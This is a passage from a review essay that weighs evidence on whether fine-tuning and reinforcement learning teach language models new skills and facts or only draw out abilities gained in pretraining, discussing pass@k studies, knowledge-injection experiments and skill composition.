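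Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a clearer case. He asked models whether statements were true, including negated ones, and separately trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states. The classifiers could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Tuning fixed this. He joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another and traced the fix to weights in the middle of the network, far from the last layer.

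Tuning can also make such information harder to use. When the same models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, tuning made their answers less accurate on average, although the hidden states still contained the information. Laubrock considers his results on representations largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but he denies that tuning affects only the final stages of processing.

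Other work suggests that tuning keeps much of the base model's structure. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues disabled one layer at a time and found a few critical layers, such as layer 23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, whose removal cut accuracy in mathematics by 60–80%. These layers were the same in the base models and in versions trained by instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. This fits the strong version but doesn't settle the question, because a model could learn a new skill that uses the same layers.

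Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that base and tuned models stored facts in nearly the same places and had very similar internal signals for whether a statement is true. But tuning also developed some new representations of facts, and the internal signal for refusing differed between the two models. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that tuning strengthened refusal signals inside the network in all six pairs of models it compared. Refusals are superficial in the sense that a small change can produce them, but tuning produces them partly by changing signals inside the network.

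*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B already contained the mechanism for agreeing too readily with users. Tuning strengthened the parts that carry the user's stated opinion and left the parts that retrieve the answer almost untouched. The strong version holds for this behaviour, but the weak version does not, because repeating the user's opinion changes the answer and not just its format.

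## Can supervised tuning teach new skills and new facts?

If tuning mainly teaches a response style, a model's score on a task with right answers should stop rising soon after the model picks up the style. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning base models on increasing numbers of examples of one task at a time. The models learned the style after about 100 examples, but their scores kept rising for thousands more.

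### Scores against the number of examples

The experiments used base models from three families, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and four kinds of task. GSM8K tested mathematics. SubQA tested multi-step questions, where a model has to chain two facts together, e.g. to name the government post held by the actress who played a certain film character. HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, tested coding, and IFEval tested instruction following. For each task the researchers trained separate copies of a model on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, up to the size of the dataset, and also scored the untuned base model.

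The scores followed a power law,

$$P = a\,D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the task. Ten times as many examples multiply the score by $10^{1/b}$. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, the paper's appendix gives $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$, so ten times more data multiplies the score by $10^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.35. On this curve, 100 examples give a score of about 36%, 1,000 give 48% and all 7,500 give 62%. Doubling the score takes about 200 times more data.

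The table shows the relative gain that the fitted constants imply for ten times more data. A 35% gain raises a score of 40 to 54.

| Task | Training examples available | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,500 | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Multi-step questions | 2,700 | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Coding | 10,000 | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Instruction following, Conifer data | 5,000 | 21% | 28% | 26% |
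| Instruction following, Dolly data | 15,000 | 12% | 16% | 17% |

Conifer's prompts contain many explicit constraints, as IFEval's do, and Dolly's mostly don't, which probably explains why Conifer examples were worth more.

The power law is only a convenient summary, since each curve has at most six points. It can't hold indefinitely, because the mathematics curve for Llama 3 8B would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples. But the rise itself seems real. Raghavendra and colleagues worried that the GSM8K test problems had leaked into pretraining data, so they scored the same mathematics models on GSM1k, a newer private test of the same kind, and saw a similar trend.

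These results count against the few-examples claim in mathematics and multi-step questions, but fit it much better in coding, at least for the two stronger models. The same curves are also good evidence for the strong version. With all 7,500 mathematics examples, Llama 2 7B reaches only about 22%, well short of the 36% that Llama 3 8B reaches with 100. The two models are close in size and trained on the same examples, so most of the gap must have arisen before tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues report that the better base model stayed ahead however much tuning data they used.

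Larger models gained more points from the same data. Going from 100 to 1,000 mathematics examples added about 15 points for Llama 3 70B and 13 for the 8B model, though the 70B model gained less in proportion to its starting score.

### Win rate against accuracy

Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They then had GPT-4o choose between the two models' answers, using the judging instructions from the LIMA study.

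| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge prefers LIMA-tuned model | Judge prefers task-tuned model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the judge preferred the LIMA-tuned model on 84.4% of problems, even though that model solved only 14.7% of them and the task-tuned model solved 46.5%. The task-tuned model was therefore right where the LIMA-tuned model was wrong on at least 31.8% of problems. If the judge saw the same answers that produced these accuracy figures, it preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of all problems (31.8 − 15.6).

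The judge did much better on SubQA, where its preferences agreed with the accuracy scores. Perhaps this is because GSM8K's training answers are terse, with bare calculations and a row of hash signs before the final number, so a model that imitates them looks unhelpful next to one that writes like a chatbot.

Human judges can make the same mistake. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a team at UC Berkeley tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation answers as equal or better. But the same kind of tuning did not improve the base models' scores on MMLU, Natural Questions (factual questions on topics Wikipedia covers) or a coding test, and some scores fell.

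The team measured how closely the models matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's answer to a prompt contained a list, the untuned LLaMA's answer also contained one 13% of the time. This rose to 81% after tuning on 150 million tokens, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 found an authoritative tone in 57% of the untuned model's answers and in 99% after tuning on only 20 million tokens. In one example, about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation model gives an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT does, but the paper marks the content as completely inaccurate.

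*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its own models, notes that tone, structure and verbosity heavily influence human evaluations, and that Meta optimizes for these factors in post-training. This is decent evidence that the weak version describes a good part of what developers tune for. But because style influences raters, win rates will tend to make tuning look like a matter of style and so confirm the weak version.

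The Berkeley team measured how supervised tuning changes accuracy on Natural Questions, both with general examples and with examples matched to the test.

| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Tuning on general conversation made both models worse at recalling facts, and tuning on similar questions made both better. The 6,000 similar questions, which ChatGPT generated from ten samples, probably didn't contain many of the test answers, so the models more likely learned to answer short factual questions from memory. The team interprets its results the same way and describes tuning as a lightweight way to train a model to extract its own knowledge.

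### Which mistakes go away with more data?

To find out why scores kept rising, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers on mathematics and SubQA from Llama 3 8B and 70B, using the base models and versions tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full dataset. GPT-4o then checked each answer for format errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, arithmetic errors. An answer could have more than one type of error.

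Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the researchers added more. "Format" here means the layout of the training solutions, which in GSM8K pose a sub-question before each step and put the final number after a delimiter. A model that has learned this layout already writes out its working, which Cobbe and colleagues had found helps a great deal by itself. The later gains must therefore come from doing the steps better.

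The paper's correlations are less convincing evidence for this. Total mistakes tracked reasoning errors very closely ($r^2$ of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 on SubQA for the 8B model), and format errors less closely (0.93 and 0.83). But each correlation has only four points, one for each version of the model, and 0.93 is still high. A wrong answer to a word problem nearly always contains a reasoning error, so the two counts would almost inevitably rise and fall together. GPT-4o was also told that the response was incorrect when it was asked to spot reasoning errors in mathematics, which may have encouraged it to find one.

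The finding that format errors level off doesn't have these problems. It is good evidence that a model learns a style from very few examples, which is the unstated premise of the few-examples claim. If we judge tuning by its effect on correct answers, the finding is also strong evidence against the weak version on these two tasks.

### New skill, or better use of an old one?

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't acquire its capabilities entirely in pretraining, because tuned models can improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". The second possibility considerably weakens that conclusion, because learning to apply reasoning the model already had is elicitation, and the strong version sets no limit on elicitation.

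Accuracy on a single attempt per problem can't show whether tuning added a skill or made an existing one more reliable. If a base model scores 10% and its tuned version scores 60%, the base model might solve the same tenth of the problems every time and never solve the rest, in which case tuning has added something. Or it might solve each problem one time in ten. With 50 attempts at each problem, the first kind of base model would still solve only 10% of them, while the second would solve about 99.5% at least once.

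A proper control would give the base model a good prompt with worked examples, sample it many times on each problem, and check the working as well as the final number. Checking the working matters because GSM8K answers are often small whole numbers, which a model can get right by chance over many attempts.

Raghavendra and colleagues did not run this control. They tested every model without examples in the prompt, to separate the effect of tuning from that of prompting. That is a sensible way to compare tuned models with each other, but it puts the base model at a disadvantage, because the prompt told it to solve the problem without showing what a solution should look like. Part of the rise from zero to 100 tuning examples probably comes from removing this disadvantage.

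Vergara-Browne and colleagues come closest to providing the missing control. The base models they tested, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, then raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. This program was very likely a compressed prompt, as most of the shortest programs in the study were. That is too little information to teach a model to solve word problems, so Olmo 3 32B must have had most of the skill already. A model can therefore score very low without examples and still have a great deal of ability, and a study that starts its curve from such a score will overstate what tuning adds. The result doesn't prove that Llama 3 8B also had most of the skill before tuning, since that model is a quarter of the size and from a different developer.

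Another approach is to keep the layout of the tuning examples but corrupt their content. If supervised tuning taught only layout, the corrupted examples should work nearly as well as correct ones. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this with OLMo-2-1B and GSM8K in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They collected mistakes that the model made by itself, such as multiplying where it should divide or using the right number in the wrong place. They inserted these mistakes into correct solutions and recalculated every later step, so that the error carried through to the end.

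After tuning on correct solutions, the model solved 43.6% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. After tuning on entirely corrupted data, it solved 13.8%, averaged over the kinds of corruption. The untuned base model had solved 22% in a single attempt, so tuning on the corrupted examples made it worse, even though they had the right layout. In a third of the set-ups, the examples had correct working and only the final answer was wrong. Some of the drop in those set-ups is trivial, because the model had learned to finish with a wrong number.

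So supervised tuning teaches content as well as form, which is a further problem for the weak version. It is weaker evidence about the strong version, because teaching a model to make mistakes it already made sometimes is much easier than teaching it a method it has never used. When Misra and colleagues followed the corrupted tuning with reinforcement learning, accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, which suggests that the bad examples had not destroyed the ability.

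The first few hundred mathematics examples probably help a model mostly by giving it access to skills it already had. The gains between 1,000 and 7,500 examples are harder to classify, and the published experiments with supervised tuning don't settle the question. Tuning could make multi-step arithmetic reliable by raising the odds of the right step each time, which would be elicitation, or by teaching new procedures.

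### Did Zhou and colleagues promise a plateau?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra's team that scores can keep rising without contradicting the hypothesis. They take it to claim only that a small amount of information is enough for a high score, while the very highest scores on some tasks may need an arbitrarily large amount. In their own results, lengthening the program from 4,358 bits to about 1.2 million, the size of a single image file, raised Olmo 3 32B's GSM8K score from 72.2% to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little more.

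They are right about the wording. The corollary in the LIMA paper is that a small set of examples can "sufficiently tune" a model, with no mention of scores levelling off. But Zhou and colleagues also reported "vastly diminishing returns" from adding data without adding variety, and they used the flat scores in their 16-fold experiment to explain why less is more. The idea of a plateau therefore predates the work of Raghavendra's team.

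If the hypothesis doesn't promise a plateau, someone has to choose what score counts as sufficient, and on the power-law curves the number of examples needed depends heavily on that choice. In mathematics, Llama 3 8B needs about 830 examples to reach three quarters of the score it gets with the full 7,500, and about 3,300 to reach nine tenths. In coding, the same model needs only about 850 examples to reach nine tenths of its 10,000-example score. A thousand examples are therefore enough for both tasks if the threshold is three quarters, but only for coding if it is nine tenths.

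The reply also changes what the examples are for. Vergara-Browne and colleagues allow a separate program for each task, and the program can contain data from that task. Zhou and colleagues tuned one assistant on 1,000 varied examples and expected it to handle whatever users asked. The power law doesn't test that claim, because Raghavendra's team tuned on one task at a time. The 14.7% result does test it. Llama 3 8B tuned on 1,000 of LIMA's own examples finished about 32 points behind a model tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples, so LIMA's examples were not enough for mathematics by any reasonable threshold. The reply therefore defends the claim that adapting a model to a given task takes little information, but not the claim that one small, general set of examples is enough for every task.

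### Can tuning add facts?

Facts are easier to study than skills because researchers can check, one at a time, whether a base model already knew them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of control, which is missing for mathematics. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions about people, places, organisations and similar subjects, such as who founded a certain movement. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four random worked examples. They collected the model's greedy answer and 16 sampled answers to each prompt, or 170 answers per question.

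They sorted the questions by the results:

- **HighlyKnown** (24% of questions): the greedy answer was right with every prompt.
- **MaybeKnown** (23%): the greedy answer was right with some of the prompts.
- **WeaklyKnown** (17%): the greedy answer was never right, but at least one sampled answer was.
- **Unknown** (36%): none of the 170 answers was right.

The test for "unknown" is strict but imperfect. If the model gives the right answer 1% of the time, there is a 20% chance that all 160 sampled answers are wrong. The category still worked well in practice, since tuned models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions, none of which appeared in the tuning data.

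Gekhman and colleagues then built tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and trained for up to 50 passes over the data. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. It performed best on new questions after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned all the examples. Supervised tuning can therefore teach a model to reproduce new facts, but slowly.

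It also has a cost. As the model learned the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it had previously answered correctly. The relation was close to linear:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the tuning set and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. With a set that is half known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, it scores about 36.4%, and the four points it lost are the price of the new facts. The same pattern appeared, with smaller coefficients, on questions about types of fact that the tuning set did not include.

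The damage was much worse when Gekhman and colleagues tuned the model only on unknown facts. On HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. It isn't clear whether the model lost the old facts or only became worse at retrieving them, but either is a strong reason not to teach many new facts this way to an assistant meant to answer factual questions well.

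One remedy was to change the answer to every unknown question in the tuning set to "I don't know". When half the questions in the set were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. However, the model now answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, fewer than before. Most people would still prefer this model because it makes far fewer false statements, but it has no more knowledge than the original.

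Gekhman and colleagues accept the hypothesis's claim that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, but deny that tuning teaches only style. Their best evidence compares tuning sets of the same size and question-and-answer format that differ only in how well the base model knew the facts. Tuning on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% accuracy on the full test, against 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, and 69.9% against 60.1% on the MaybeKnown test questions. Format can't explain the difference, since both sets shared it. The model seems to have learned from the less certain facts how to retrieve things it only half knew. This fits the strong version of the hypothesis and contradicts the weak one.

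The study covers only one model, because categorizing the questions required running it more than 15 million times, and it tests only short answers to isolated questions. But its conclusion about facts agrees with earlier work by Kirstain and colleagues, in which training on thousands of extra trivia questions hardly helped a model answer new ones.

### News from after the cutoff

Raghavendra and colleagues studied the same question using facts that a base model should not have known. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and called the set Facts100. For each event they wrote a direct question and a two-step question that also depends on an older fact. For example, one direct question is which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the matching two-step question is who that artist's father is.

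The experiment tested the base model and a model already tuned on multi-step questions that included no news from after the cutoff. The models received the events either through further fine-tuning, with the direct questions as prompts, or through a prompt containing the relevant event at test time.

| | Direct, base model | Direct, tuned model | Two-step, base model | Two-step, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
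| No new facts | 8% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| Facts supplied by fine-tuning | 65% | 81% | 37% | 55% |
| Facts supplied in the prompt | 49% | 86% | 34% | 71% |

The top row is odd because the tuned model answered 32% of the direct questions correctly without having seen the news, four times as many as the base model. Raghavendra and colleagues rightly treat both scores as poor, but a model can't learn about the events of 2023 from a dataset that contains none of them. Either some answers, such as Miley Cyrus, were easy to guess, or some news from after the cutoff was in the pretraining data and tuning made it easier to retrieve. In both cases, not all 100 facts were as new as they assume.

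The direct questions in the second row are also an easy test, because the models had trained on those same questions. The two-step questions are a better test, since they require the model to use the new fact. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's two-step score by 25 points and the tuned model's by 28, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 100 questions. So supervised tuning did teach facts that a model could reason with, to a modest extent. The tuned model started from a higher score, but its earlier training in reasoning didn't make it better at absorbing new facts.

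When the facts were in the prompt, however, the base model gained 22 points and the tuned model gained 44. Tuning on multi-step questions had made the model much better at using information in its prompt, an ability that is neither a fact nor a style. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried LIMA's 1,000 examples as preparation. With the event in the prompt, the LIMA-tuned model scored 48% on the two-step questions, so general assistant tuning closed 14 points of the 37-point gap between the base model and the model tuned on multi-step questions. The comparison is a little unfair, since the multi-step model was tuned on 2,700 examples rather than 1,000.

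Continuing pretraining on the news for three passes raised the base model's score on the two-step questions only slightly, to 16%. This qualifies the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, because a few passes over a text didn't put its facts into the model in a usable form. Question-and-answer examples did better, perhaps because the model practised retrieving each fact while learning it.

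Hallucination remained a problem throughout. When the models got two-step questions wrong, they had often recalled the event incorrectly. The tuned model made this error less often but still made it, which agrees with Gekhman and colleagues.

### Why new facts spread where they shouldn't

Later work has tried to explain the side effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding from the same year that, after learning new facts, a model gives the new answers a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. For example, one of Gekhman and colleagues' unknown facts was that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County. On this account, a model that has learned the fact too well might start to give Hubbard County as the location of other places. The paper itself separates the types of knowledge and task that earlier studies had mixed together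 in their tuning data.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the dominant view as holding that supervised tuning draws out what a model learned in pretraining, and that forcing in new knowledge at this stage disrupts the model's consistency and worsens hallucination. This description summarizes earlier studies, including the one by Gekhman and colleagues, and adds no new evidence. It also claims more than the Facts100 results support, since tuned models there used a good share of the new facts correctly.

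Meta has acted on the same advice. According to Gekhman and colleagues, it chose examples for Llama 3's instruction tuning that were consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. If developers deliberately keep new facts out of their tuning data, the strong version will be true of facts in their models, but partly because of that choice.

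## Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning or draw out what is there?

Zhou and colleagues wrote about chat tuning, and so far much of the evidence concerns it too. The main test of the hypothesis is now the reinforcement learning that developers have used since 2025 to train reasoning models at length on problems whose answers a program can check. This training uses far more compute than LIMA's, raises scores by large margins, and gives the model no examples of a style to copy. If it still only draws out what the model learned in pretraining, the strong version will have passed a very demanding test. The weak version is hard to defend either way, because the reward depends on right answers.

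### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers usually approach the question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is right. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A base model with $p = 0.02$ fails 98% of single attempts, but about 99% of sets of 256 samples contain a correct answer.

Two models can rank differently on a benchmark's average pass@k depending on k. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After training, its chance is 90% on 70% of the problems and zero on the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 63%, while its pass@256 has fallen from 99% to 70%.

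Researchers also have to fix the number of samples. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model could solve it at least once under unlimited resampling. With plain sampling, even an untrained model would pass this test, for the reason Li and Liu gave. Nucleus sampling makes some solutions strictly impossible, but then the boundary depends on the cutoff, so researchers still need a finite sample budget.

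### Does the base model already solve the same problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and questions about images, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The mathematics experiments started from true base models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while the coding and image experiments started from models that had already had some tuning.

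The trained models did better on a single try, but as the number of tries $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of the same 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

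Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems from the Omni-MATH set. They tested it on 821 other problems from that set and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They tried six training algorithms, including GRPO and Reinforce++. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
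|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |

They conclude that base models consistently overtake trained ones, which is slightly stronger than these figures support. At $k = 256$, models trained with each of the six algorithms scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500, and three did on Omni-MATH. The differences are small, so the table is better evidence that training added almost nothing to the set of solvable problems than that it shrank the set. The set did shrink in the longer GRPO run, but some of that may be overfitting, since between steps 150 and 450 the single-try score rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the test problems.

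Lucky guesses are a serious worry at these sample sizes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could sometimes guess the answer without working through the problem, and found a similar pattern on the other 18. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved and, after excluding one ambiguous case, found at least one sound solution for five of six.

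One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct shows how difficult this judgement can be. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items, and the model eventually finds a valid method and the right answer, 73. However, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel out. The base model had the method, but whether it had the skill depends on how reliably a model must apply a method to count as having the skill.

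Yue and colleagues also gave a base model the answers that reinforcement learning had produced for two AIME problems and measured how well it predicted them, token by token. The base model predicted them about as well as its own more typical answers. This is weaker evidence than the sampling results, partly because it covers only two problems and partly because an average over tokens can hide the few that matter. The token-swapping experiments showed that a few positions can account for the whole gain in accuracy.

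The study is good evidence for the strong version for training runs of this length, on tasks like these. It also counts against the weak version, since the single-try score on MATH500 more than doubled. Part of that rise surely comes from better formatting. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and they note that these models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers without them.

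The pattern has reappeared in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run on Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but lets it solve essentially no new ones. But the averages alone can't establish that last point, because a model could gain some problems while losing others.

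Yue and colleagues got a different result when they tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions written by its stronger R1 model. The distilled model clearly beat the base model at every $k$. The study's clearest sign of new ability therefore comes from supervised fine-tuning, the method that LIMA used and that the hypothesis was originally about.

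### Skills made from other skills

On MATH500, the base model in the table solved 96.2% of the problems within 256 samples, so training could add at most 19 of the 500. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, see this as a general flaw and argue that the claim that reinforcement learning merely reranks a model's existing answers holds only for tasks where the base model already does well.

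They built a task without this problem, in which the model has to predict what a function does to a string of letters. Suppose $f$ reverses a string and $g$ doubles every letter, so that $g(f(\text{cat}))$ is "ttaacc". The model first learned the single functions through ordinary next-token training. Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at them but did not teach it to combine them. Reinforcement learning on simple combinations did teach it to combine them, and the model then solved longer chains of functions than any in its training. The ability also carried over to a different task for which the model already had the individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

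Yuan and colleagues think a combination of old skills is a new skill, and compare it to the way people learn. A defender of the strong version could answer that the old skills came from earlier training. On the demanding reading, though, that isn't enough, because the defender has to show that the base model sometimes produces the combination.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could check this much more closely because they created the pretraining data themselves. They trained a small model from scratch on a made-up language of rewriting rules, such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter, and was rewarded only if its steps were in the right format and the final letter was correct. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems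 one rule at a time.

The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems at least once in 1,024 attempts each. It failed all 32,768 attempts at the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, so its average chance of success on those was very probably below 1 in 10,000 per attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts.

It did so by learning shortcuts. Instead of taking the two steps above, it would turn "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training iterations, and they overtook single steps at around 12,500. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts from earlier in training rather than finding them by chance. A second model, which trained only on copies of its own successful answers, improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also took many more invalid shortcuts, because copying a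 successful answer also copies any mistakes in it.

The result of this experiment depended heavily on the 256-token limit. With more room, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time, so part of what it learned was how to use fewer tokens. But compressing several steps into one is also a large part of expertise in mathematics. The result did not depend entirely on the artificial language either. Qwen3-4B learned in the same way to simplify logic circuits, solving within 16 attempts problems that it had rarely solved in 1,024 attempts before training.

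Another possible reason for the conflict with Yue and colleagues is the amount of training. Their longest reported GRPO run was 450 steps, and they left open whether more training would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, claims that it would. As Abdulsalam and colleagues summarize it, prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

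Some results that seem to show reinforcement learning expanding a model's abilities could also come from elicitation. *KARL* (2026), a paper on agents that search for knowledge, compares the best score among $k$ attempts before and after three rounds of reinforcement learning. One attempt by the trained model matched eight by the original, and two beat sixteen. The paper takes this as evidence that the model learned something beyond what it already knew. But if training had simply raised the success rate on every problem from 10% to 60%, one attempt would succeed 60% of the time, against 57% for eight by the original, and two would succeed 84% of the time, against 81% for sixteen. Elicitation alone would therefore produce the same pattern, and only a much larger sampling budget could distinguish the two explanations.

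### How reweighting can reach new problems

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model sometimes does. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, express this as a condition on the steps in a model's solutions. Let $p$ be the probability that a solution contains a certain step, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances of a correct answer with and without that step. Among the rewarded solutions, the share that contain the step exceeds $p$ by

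$$\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

If a step occurs in 1% of solutions and raises the chance of success from 5% to 50%, about 9% of the rewarded solutions contain it, and training on those solutions makes the step more common. If the step never occurs, none of the rewarded solutions contain it, however useful it would be.

This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model, because gains on individual steps compound. Suppose a hard problem requires five unusual steps and the base model takes each one 1% of the time. It solves the problem once in ten billion attempts, too rarely to count as having the skill. Training on easier problems that need only one of these steps could raise each to 90%, and the model would then solve the hard problem 59% of the time, even though each update only reweighted something it already did. Yue's and Abdulsalam's teams could therefore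 both be right, and whether a study finds new ability may depend on whether its test problems require long chains of rare steps.

The training problems also have to be hard enough to make combining skills worthwhile. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary problems solved 40% of problems that chained three questions together, and 69% when its training included chains of two. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the game Countdown, where the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. What the models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to games with more numbers and to expression shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes stayed difficult, which an overall pass@k score would not show.

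### When the ingredients are missing

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. Their problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping around at 11, with scrambled names for the numbers so that the model could not just rely on ordinary arithmetic. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a list of operations to a given number, which suits forward reasoning. In an inversion problem, it receives the result and must find the starting number, which suits backward reasoning.

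They tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on examples of one method or both, using problems of two to five steps, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The table gives the percentage of the longer problems that each copy solved in one try, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Methods in the supervised examples | Inversion, before | Inversion, after | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after |
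|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 38.9 | 96.0 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Forward only | 10.7 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Both | 27.1 | 94.1 | 64.3 | 97.1 |

The copy that could use both methods at first chose between them roughly at random, but within about 40 training steps it learned to match the method to the problem. The copies that could use only one method got better at it, sometimes dramatically, but never developed the other, even though the two differ only in the order of their operations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed no new methods in any of their experiments. These results are the clearest demonstration that reinforcement learning can produce a large gain through selection and practice alone.

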